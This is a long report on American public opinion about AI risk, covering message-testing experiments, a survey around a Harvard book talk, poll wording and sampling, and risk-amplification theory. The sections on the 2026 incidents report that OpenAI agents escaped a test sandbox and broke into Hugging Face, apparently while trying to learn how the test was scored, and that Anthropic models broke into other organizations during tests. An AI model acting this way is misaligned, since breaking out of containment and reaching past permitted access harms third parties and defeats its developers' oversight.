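According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by holding on to their existing beliefs and playing down the reminder. If so, people would dismiss a slogan like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The evidence for terror management theory is uncertain. *Many Labs 4* (2022), a replication project in 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments. The theory also fits the MaxDiff ranking poorly, since messages about weapons of mass destruction and teenage suicide, which also concern death, ranked above those about existential risk. In the headline experiments, extinction warnings raised concern about catastrophe, whereas a strong defensive reaction should have lowered it. Outside an experiment, however,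 people may avoid thoughts of death by not clicking on the article.

Research on frightening health messages suggests another explanation. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) and found that such messages generally worked, and more so when they told people how to protect themselves. Smokers can respond to a warning by quitting, but people warned that AI may kill everyone usually have nothing they can do about it.

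#### Underestimating exponential growth

People usually underestimate how large something will become if it grows by a constant percentage. Suppose an AI system's score on some measure doubles every four months. After three years, it will have doubled nine times and reached 512 times its starting value. Someone who expects the score to rise every four months by the same amount as in the first four will predict only 10 times the starting value. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself seem unrealistic to the public.

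Experiments have found the bias even in highly educated people. But warnings about mass job loss also assume that AI will improve quickly, and they did best in the same test. The bias also explains complacency about timing better than it explains disbelief. If dangerous AI will arrive in 2030, a person who expects it in 2060 could still agree that it is dangerous.

#### Nothing to relate it to

People remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Parents can easily picture a teenager confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This explanation fits the MaxDiff ranking best, and a newer experiment tested its underlying idea on two other topics.

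In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their circumstances and begins a story in which a danger affects them. The participants then continue the story with suggestions from an AI model. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was that cuts to science funding had left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist appointment. In the other, with 894 people, it was that a cyberattack on satellites had disrupted the participant's daily life. Some people instead read a story written by experts, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects of the personal stories relative to the spread of people's answers, as it does for the vividness experiments.

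| Topic | Comparison group | How close the risk felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite attack | Expert story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but they increased policy support much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is a less polarizing topic. They also asked more detailed policy questions in the satellite experiment, which may explain part of the difference. People who knew little about a topic beforehand generally responded more.

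A cyberattack that cuts off banking resembles the satellite story, so this technique might work for that kind of AI disaster. It would be harder to use for extinction, since participants would have to write about a world in which they and everyone they know are dead.

Stories can also help people think of dangers they would otherwise miss. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 categories. Without a story, three categories accounted for 79 percent of the answers, and the answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across 5 categories (2^*H*, where *H* is the Shannon entropy). That number rose to 8 with a story and to 13 with a story and an interactive discussion.

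People may be less alarmed by a scenario if they have to work out the danger for themselves. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 students, most of them in technical subjects. The students were more concerned about risks the survey named than about realistic uses of AI that it described without naming any risk.

### A book talk at Harvard

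On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

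Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Because the answers were ranges, the median could only move by a whole range, here 20 points, even if few people changed their minds. In total, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept the same answer.

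| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The survey had no control group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and people answered while the talk was fresh and may have felt pressure to agree with it. The results therefore can't show how the general public would respond to the talk, or whether the change lasted. Still, none of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject lowered their estimates, so the hour-long talk on extinction does not seem to have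 made newcomers defensive.

Noah Wilson reports a similar reaction to a much shorter explanation in a pilot study, where people spent about three minutes reading an article on superintelligence. The article was based on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell honest applicants from those who only seem honest. Afterwards, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The analogy gives readers a familiar situation to think about, which is a way to address the third proposed barrier.

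### Expert warnings and a real incident

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey in which the research group AI Impacts tested several written arguments for AI risk on Americans. The argument that experts are worried, which is the most common one in public, did worst at raising people's estimates of the danger. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of arguments about dangerous new AI agents. The ranking is tentative because all the arguments, including a control, were rated about equally compelling.

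Counterarguments seemed to matter more. When AI Impacts added them, the effect of the arguments reversed. At Harvard, Soares could reply to each objection, which may be why his audience still moved towards his view.

Expert warnings also did poorly in focus groups from the summer of 2026, described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants turned a dial up or down as they heard a message, to show their moment-to-moment reactions. The message tested in late July supported its case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of three AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

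In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped dismissing future dangers as implausible fearmongering. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. If familiar films make AI warnings easier to dismiss, a real incident may counter that effect.

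This is the only one of these tests to use an actual AI incident, but Engagious gives no scores or number of participants. Between rounds, Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like a Hollywood movie. Any of these changes could have helped.

### Ratings, fear and political action

None of these tests exposed people to a frightening event. Someone who reads about a blackout in a survey still has power, and nobody around them is afraid. The tests therefore provide better evidence about the second link of the chain, in which individuals see a danger, than about the later links.

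Expressed support is also a poor guide to whether people will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to change both attitudes and behaviour, with 14,779 participants. The models got people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were correlated. Giving people information changed their attitudes, but there was no sign that it changed their behaviour. The messages that win a MaxDiff test may therefore not be the ones that get people to contact a representative.

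The headline experiments (2024), the MaxDiff test (October 2025) and the Harvard talk (March 2026) all came before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. A warning about loss of control may have become more believable since then. But most of Engagious's participants still knew nothing of the attack weeks after it happened, so news coverage alone had not yet affected them as the focus group did.

### Which danger to lead with

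Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that communicators should lead with concrete harms. They expect anger and worry about jobs and children to make AI a prominent issue. They hope the resulting laws will require safety tests, independent audits and liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that the effort could instead produce only age restrictions or symbolic bans. The laws on chatbots and intimate images have been similarly narrow.

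Other campaigners think extinction warnings would work if more people heard them explained and believed them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, on a "massive awareness gap with the public". The videos on the group's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million. The reactions of newcomers at Harvard support this view. However, people can know the arguments well and remain unconvinced, as the median AI researcher apparently did in 2023, estimating the risk at 5 percent.

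The two strategies are partly compatible. Engagious recommends starting with jobs, children and other present problems, then telling the Hugging Face story, and finally raising catastrophe and proposing specific rules. Its participants supported the six policies in the July test whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, so a campaign for measures such as incident reporting may not need to persuade anyone that AI could end humanity. A campaign to halt development of more powerful AI probably would need to, because its supporters would have to give up far more to prevent a danger they had never seen.

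## What polls show about fear of AI

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were uneasy about AI even without a message from an experimenter or campaigner. Polls are less clear about which harm worries people most and how many expect extinction. Hardly anyone mentions AI when pollsters ask what is wrong with the country.

### The overall level of concern

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys for Our World in Data. In all five, more people gave a negative answer about AI than a positive one.

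*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports another survey, by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. In Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears, researchers ask people how afraid they are of many different things. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* summarizes the Chapman results in Greek.

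The table gives the questions in shortened form. The Quinnipiac, Pew and Ipsos results come from Roser's comparison.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives? | Harm 55%, good 34% |
| Chapman | 7–21 April | 1,221 | How afraid are you that AI will harm the political process? | Afraid or very afraid 51.9% |
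| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned or more excited? | Concerned 52%, excited 9%, a middle answer 37% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI in the United States developing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8%, about right 25% |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the *Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | Extremely bad 17%, extremely good 2% |

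Opinion of AI has worsened over the longer term. When Pew first asked its question in November 2021, about two people were more concerned than excited for every one who was more excited than concerned. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. The question's wording also changed. In 2021, Pew introduced it by explaining that AI programs learn tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures. These harmless examples may have made people a little less concerned, but they probably don't account for a change that large.

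### Random samples and volunteers

Roser included only surveys with probability samples, in which people are invited at random. Quinnipiac's interviewers called randomly generated telephone numbers. The other four pollsters used online panels whose members had been recruited at random, mostly by mail to randomly selected addresses. All five then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the adult population. For example, if young men made up 5 percent of a sample but 10 percent of all adults, each young man's answer would count twice.

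Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Roser left these out because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its randomly selected panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

Careless answers are one likely cause of such errors. Suppose that 3 percent of people really hold an opinion, and that one respondent in ten clicks "agree" or "disagree" at random. The poll will then find

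0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.7%

which is more than twice the true share. An opinion held by half the population would still come out at 50 percent. Opt-in polls are therefore least reliable on rare and extreme opinions, which may include near-certainty that AI will destroy humanity.

Random samples have errors too. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error on a result near 50 percent is about

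1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

A simple random sample of 2,140 people, the number AP-NORC surveyed, would have a margin of error of 2.1 points. AP-NORC reports 2.9, mainly because weighting counts some people's answers more than others'. A simple random sample of about 1,140 people would have the same margin. With a margin of 2.9 points, the share who think AI is developing too quickly is probably between 61 and 67 percent.

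That margin of error covers only chance differences between the sample and the population. Many people who receive an invitation ignore it, and weighting can't correct the result if those who take part are more worried about AI than others of the same age, sex and education.

### Middle answers and missing options

Quinnipiac and Pew found almost the same share of negative answers (55 and 52 percent) but very different shares of positive ones (34 and 9 percent). Pew offered a middle answer, and 37 percent chose it. A May survey by Gallup and Bentley University also offered one, and again only 9 percent answered positively. This suggests that people with a good opinion of AI hold it less firmly than people with a bad one, and are more likely to choose a middle answer when offered one. The comparison is not exact, because a person can think AI will do more good than harm without being excited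 about it.

The options a poll offers matter even more in questions about policy. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a poll for Politico, a political news site, in which 48 percent wanted to pause AI development, 31 percent wanted it to continue and 22 percent did not know. In the same month, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30 percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Apparently, many people who would choose a pause over continuing as before prefer a slowdown to either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

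A campaigner could therefore quote a real poll to say that half the country wanted a pause that September, and an industry lobbyist could do the same to say that fewer than a third wanted to stop.

### Which harms worry people most

Public concern about different kinds of AI harm is best compared within a single survey. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about human survival, while Chapman's researchers found that 51.9 percent feared harm to politics. These figures don't show that extinction is the greater worry, because being "somewhat concerned" is much milder than being afraid.

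Chapman's survey is useful here because its questions are about fear itself. AI's harm to the political process ranked third among all the fears, behind corrupt government officials (61.1 percent) and American involvement in a new world war (58 percent). AI's harm to the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7 percent, below the serious illness (51.8 percent) and death (50.6 percent) of a loved one. These figures are so close, with a margin of error of 3.8 points, that another sample could easily have put them in a different order. AI appeared in the top ten for the first time in 2026, but that was also the first year the survey included questions specifically about AI, so the ranking doesn't show that the fear was new.

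About as many Americans fear what AI will do to politics as fear that someone they love will fall seriously ill. People who fear AI's effect on politics could have in mind anything from fake videos to the lobbying power of AI companies. Gazzetta quotes Seth Benzell, a professor at Chapman, as saying that fears of AI go beyond automation and job losses to its effects on society, politics and the economy.

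#### Misuse and autonomous agents

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents than about human misuse. People who worried a great deal about both had to pick one, so that figure leaves out those who worried about agents but chose misuse. CBS News found in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Other answers suggest that people care a great deal about human control, one of the qualities in the psychometric ratings. In Labow's AP-NORC results, about eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. 81 percent wanted both, 14 percent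 chose a human alone, and 3 percent chose the AI alone. Wanting both can be sensible, because a second reader might catch some of the AI's mistakes. But the 14 percent who chose a human alone were accepting a less accurate reading to avoid using AI.

#### Suspicion of AI companies

Some of what pollsters record as fear of AI may be distrust of the people who make it. In May, CBS News (2026) asked adults what AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for:

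| Aim | Yes |
|---|---|
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% |

Many people thought the companies had both good and bad aims. At least 49 percent must have thought they wanted both to replace workers and to advance science and medicine, since 78 and 71 percent add up to 149 percent. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29 percent did not have much.

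People who already suspect the companies' motives may be quick to blame them for an accident. They would then tend to feel anger more than fear, as in the cases of the two teenagers and of Grok.

### Three ways to ask about extinction

The share of Americans who seem to believe that AI could end humanity ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the lowest of the three figures below, from a poll for the magazine *The Argument*. The research firm Public First conducted the Politico poll.

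| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity go extinct | Likely 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | How concerned they are about human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |

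Quinnipiac's full question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" People can express concern about this even if they think it very unlikely, and the wording also covers a system that threatens human survival without ending it. *The Argument* set a higher bar by asking for a prediction.

Politico's scale is in between. Adding its top three answers gives 63 percent, and adding only the top two gives 37 percent. Which total better represents belief in extinction depends on what people mean by a "moderate" risk. One person may have 2 percent in mind and another 40 percent. A 2 percent chance of human extinction would be an enormous danger, but someone who gives that estimate still thinks AI very probably won't destroy humanity.

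Besides their wording, the polls differ in whom they surveyed, when and how. *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters, while the other two surveyed adults. Politico's 2,064 respondents answered online, days after current and former employees of Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, and they may be less willing to tell an interviewer that the end of humanity doesn't concern them. These differences could account for several percentage points, but probably not for the gap between 27 and 73 percent.

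None of the three questions asks people for a probability or a date. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans for the chance of extinction from any cause within a century, and the median answer was 5 percent. This is consistent with 27 percent telling *The Argument* that extinction from AI was likely, because a median shows only that half the answers were at or below 5 percent. A quarter of the population could still have given very high answers.

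The questions also do not measure how often people think about extinction or what they would give up to prevent it. A respondent who says she is "very concerned" may have formed that opinion during the call and forgotten it soon afterward.

### Whether AI comes to mind

In *The Argument*'s poll, most voters who thought extinction likely did not list AI among their top two issues. Only 6 percent of all voters listed it. Jain reports that 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and did list it.

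Those 2 percent make up about 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely. Among other voters, between 5 and 6 percent listed AI. So believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to call it a top issue. The figures are rounded, so the real gap could be a few points larger, or zero.

Jain's title says that these voters don't care, but some may instead think that nothing can be done, and others may not see how their vote would help. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, while 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. A voter who thinks both parties would handle AI badly has little reason to choose between them on that issue, however frightened she is.

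#### Open questions and lists

Each month, Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026, July results). Answers about the advancement of computers and technology never exceeded 1 percent between March and September 2026. But many other issues that people call important when they see them on a list also stay at or below 1 percent.

The next table compares Gallup's September results with those in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Pew asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in that year's congressional midterms.

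| Issue | Very important to vote (Pew) | Most important problem (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84% | 31% (all economic problems) |
| Health care | 68% | 3% |
| Education | 62% | 1% |
| Immigration | 59% | 10% |
| Violent crime | 52% | 1% (all crime) |
| Abortion | 46% | 1% |
| Gun policy | 45% | Under 0.5% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% | 1% (computers and technology) |
| Environment and climate | 41% | 1% |

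AI ranked eleventh of Pew's 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy, but it ranked no lower than either on Gallup's question.

Listing an issue in a poll question can greatly increase the share of people who choose it. For *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked some Americans an open question about the country's most important problem, and about 2 percent named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Other people heard those four problems read out and could still name a different one, but about 60 percent chose one of the four.

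In *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (1986), Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick examine why the same divergence appeared for nuclear war, a danger more like AI catastrophe. Few Americans named it in answer to the open question, but many more chose it from a list. People answering the open question had to search their memories for a problem, and the ones that came to mind most easily were presumably those they met every week, such as prices and unemployment. Their answers are therefore poor evidence that they did not mind the prospect of nuclear war.

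The word "today" in Gallup's question probably also leads fewer people to name future dangers. Someone who is sure that AI will be catastrophic in 2035 can truthfully answer that the most important problem facing the country today is food prices.

Lists are still useful because they help show what people will accept as important once a politician or campaigner raises it. An issue can also matter politically even if few people name it on the open question. Hardly anyone names guns or abortion as the country's most important problem, but American politicians fight hard over both because organized groups and committed voters reward or punish them for their positions.

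Answers to the open question can also change quickly. In Gallup's series, 39 percent of Americans named an economic problem in early September 2001. In October, after the attacks of 11 September, 20 percent did. The economy had not improved, but the attacks had drawn people's attention away from it. A low figure for AI in September 2026 is therefore a poor forecast of what people would say a month after an AI disaster.

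### The midterm elections

The clearest sign that voters acted on their concern about AI in the November 2026 elections involved data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), exit polls found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. The Democrats Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had made data centres central to their campaigns.

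Calling an issue "a major factor" is a weak test of its importance, though, because voters can say it of several issues. In the same exit polls, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When asked to choose their single most important issue from a list, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second.

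Party loyalty also limited the effect. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, but most of them still voted for Republican candidates. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but an exit poll can't show whether the issue won votes for Democrats or whether people who already supported the party were more likely to dislike data centres.

Before the election, Pew asked registered voters how they felt about political leaders who support building data centres near them. Sixty-one percent of the voters disliked such leaders, including 43 percent of all voters who disliked them "a lot", and 8 percent liked them. These answers give local politicians a good reason to oppose data centres.

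Votes against data centres are limited evidence of concern about other AI risks. Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centres, but earlier CBS polling found that the opposition stemmed from concerns about the environment and local resources. Someone could vote against a data centre because of its demand for water without supporting safety tests on AI models.

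### General worry and personal experience

People are much more worried about what AI will do to the country than about what it will do to them. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities. According to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026), only 30 percent feared it would make their own job obsolete. In April 2025, the figures were 56 and 21 percent. The German survey described earlier showed the same pattern.

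These answers can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in five, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of those who expected to keep theirs. But many may be too optimistic about themselves, as the Italian workers were about online threats. Either way, far fewer people see job loss as a proximate harm to themselves than the 70 percent figure suggests, which may help explain why so few name AI as a top issue.

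Regular users of AI tend to be somewhat less afraid of it. In Chapman's survey, 46 percent of those who used it at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. Finding AI helpful may make people less afraid of it, or people who distrust it may avoid using it. Many Americans evidently use AI every week and still fear it could damage their political system.

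The same combination exists in Britain. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that people there worry about AI, particularly about privacy and trust, but that half of them use it every week. Someone who worries about privacy has a reason to stop typing personal questions into a chatbot, so continued use suggests that for many Britons the worry does not outweigh the convenience. Worry about extinction is different, because one person who stopped using AI would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

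There is also little sign that AI is a leading national concern outside the United States. Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the top concerns, and concludes that daily experiences and perceptions shape national concerns more than external indicators alone. Americans were unusual mainly in ranking politics first, as people in only eight other countries did, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Some of the people who named work may have been thinking of AI. But the interviews ended before the agent incidents of 2026, so they cannot show whether those incidents made AI more salient abroad.

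## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the public response

Alarm about AI becomes a political force only if it spreads. This spread is the third link in the chain from event to state action, and social scientists have two main accounts of how it happens. They can compare both accounts with the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests and broke into the computers of real organizations. On most measures, American opinion of AI changed little between that spring and autumn, and several of the changes that look like responses to the incidents had started earlier.

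### The social amplification of risk

The social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and groups enlarge or shrink the public response to an event. Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced the idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why some accidents that do little damage have enormous consequences. In their account, the process runs roughly as follows:

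1. An event occurs, or someone publishes a finding about a hazard.
2. The news passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, government agencies, campaign groups and a person's own friends. Each station leaves out some details, stresses others and adds an interpretation.
3. People judge the danger and respond, for example by avoiding a product, protesting or suing.
4. Their responses have effects of their own, such as lost sales or new rules, which can spread from one company to a whole industry.
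5. News of these effects passes through the stations again and may start another round.

Kasperson and colleagues thought that heavy coverage could raise alarm even if much of it was reassuring, and that public disputes between experts could do the same.

The 1987 radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, is a standard example of an accident in which far more people lost money because of public fear than fell ill from radiation. Scavengers took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic and opened it. Four people died within weeks, and doctors found contamination in 249 people. But more than 100,000 people queued to be checked, buyers elsewhere avoided the region's farm produce, and some hotels turned away people from the city.

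The framework describes such cases better than it predicts them. It counts a large response as amplification and a small one as attenuation, so no outcome could prove it wrong. The word "amplification" also implies a true level of risk that the stations distort, and nobody knows that level for AI catastrophe. Some parts of the framework can be tested, though. In a 1992 article, Renn and colleagues compared 128 hazard events and found that public reactions depended more on how many people were exposed than on how many were hurt.

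### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, in which people repeat a fear because others do, and each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind and so more believable. They wrote that people may repeat the fear because they take what others say as evidence, or because they fear for their reputations if they disagree.

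A small example shows how the first reason can mislead a group of sensible people. Suppose that a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that each person's private judgement is right two times in three. Anna thinks the danger is real and says so. Ben independently reaches the same view and says so too. Clara privately thinks there is no danger, but she has two opinions against her one, and the odds that the danger is real are

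(2 × 2) / 2 = 2 to 1

She therefore agrees with Anna and Ben, and everyone after her faces the same odds and does the same, so a thousand people may end up agreeing based on two private judgements. If there is no danger, the chance that Anna and Ben are both wrong and start a false alarm this way is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

Kuran and Sunstein called people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Residents led by Lois Gibbs campaigned from 1978, the story became national news, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein thought people were more afraid than the evidence of harm justified. That judgement is open to dispute, since chemicals were seeping into people's homes, and a cascade can spread true beliefs as easily as false ones.

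### Attenuation

Stations can also weaken the response to a serious hazard. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. Radon has no smell, no company makes it, and its victims die one at a time, years after exposure, so journalists have little to report and campaigners have nobody to accuse.

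The example with Anna and Ben also works in reverse. If the danger is real but both happen to think it imaginary, Clara will keep her worry to herself. A person who is uneasy about AI but never hears friends mention it may conclude that the worry is odd. This would help explain how concern can be common in polls but rare in answers to open questions.

### From the July break-in to the September warnings

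The timeline below draws on OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and on news reports by Anadolu Agency, Fortune, NDTV, Reuters and ANI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
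| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organizations during faulty tests, the first in April |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports on the July break-in |
| 5–11 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns and warns that AI could kill everyone; Anthropic discloses a fourth break-in |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorse it |

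METR, which measures what AI models can do, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Neither company knew at first what had happened, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

The incidents had some of the qualities that should give an event high signal value. The technology was new, and its makers had lost control of it. However, the victims were organizations, no injuries came to light, and few members of the public were exposed. If Renn and colleagues are right about exposure, a break-in that shut down people's bank accounts would have caused more alarm. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard about Hugging Face.

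The news seems to have affected people inside the industry more than people outside it. Within about a week in September, Coxon resigned, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, and the heads of three rival companies agreed that development should slow. This looks like a reputational cascade, in which each person who speaks makes it safer for the next to speak. Musk's endorsement was just the words "Dario is right", with no evidence of his own.

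There are simpler explanations, though. The insiders had all seen the same incidents and may have reached the same conclusion separately. Some had also held these views for years. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Musk spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023, and that in 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four. Their joint call for a slower pace was what was new by September 2026. They may also have had commercial reasons for it, since a slowdown that binds every company would hurt each of them less than slowing down alone.

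President Trump, by contrast, played down the risk by calling the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Americans who trusted him therefore heard the warnings and his dismissal of them at about the same time.

### Polls before and after

If the incidents alarmed the public, answers to the same poll question should differ between spring and autumn. Few pollsters asked the same question in both seasons, so the table gives the closest comparisons.

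| Opinion | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | Quinnipiac | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk (registered voters) | Reuters/Ipsos | About 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |
| AI is developing too fast | Ipsos, then AP-NORC | 66% (by June 2026) | 64% (September 2026) |
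| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Opposed to an AI data centre in their community | Quinnipiac | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (by October 2026) |

The Quinnipiac University Poll describes its September result on AI in daily life as little changed from March. But that question is a poor test of alarm about rogue agents, because someone who read about the Hugging Face incident might come to fear what AI will do in ten years without expecting it to harm them next week.

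The question about humankind fits the incidents much better, and the answers barely changed. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a survey of 3,526 registered voters that ended on 5 October, after both the incidents and the warnings. The level was much the same in 2023, when 61 percent of adults believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The wording and the population differ, but within six months of ChatGPT's release, most Americans already seem to have thought AI could be this dangerous. Someone who agreed in 2023 and had since gone from mild unease to dread could only agree again in 2026, because a question about whether a catastrophe is possible does not measure how afraid people are.

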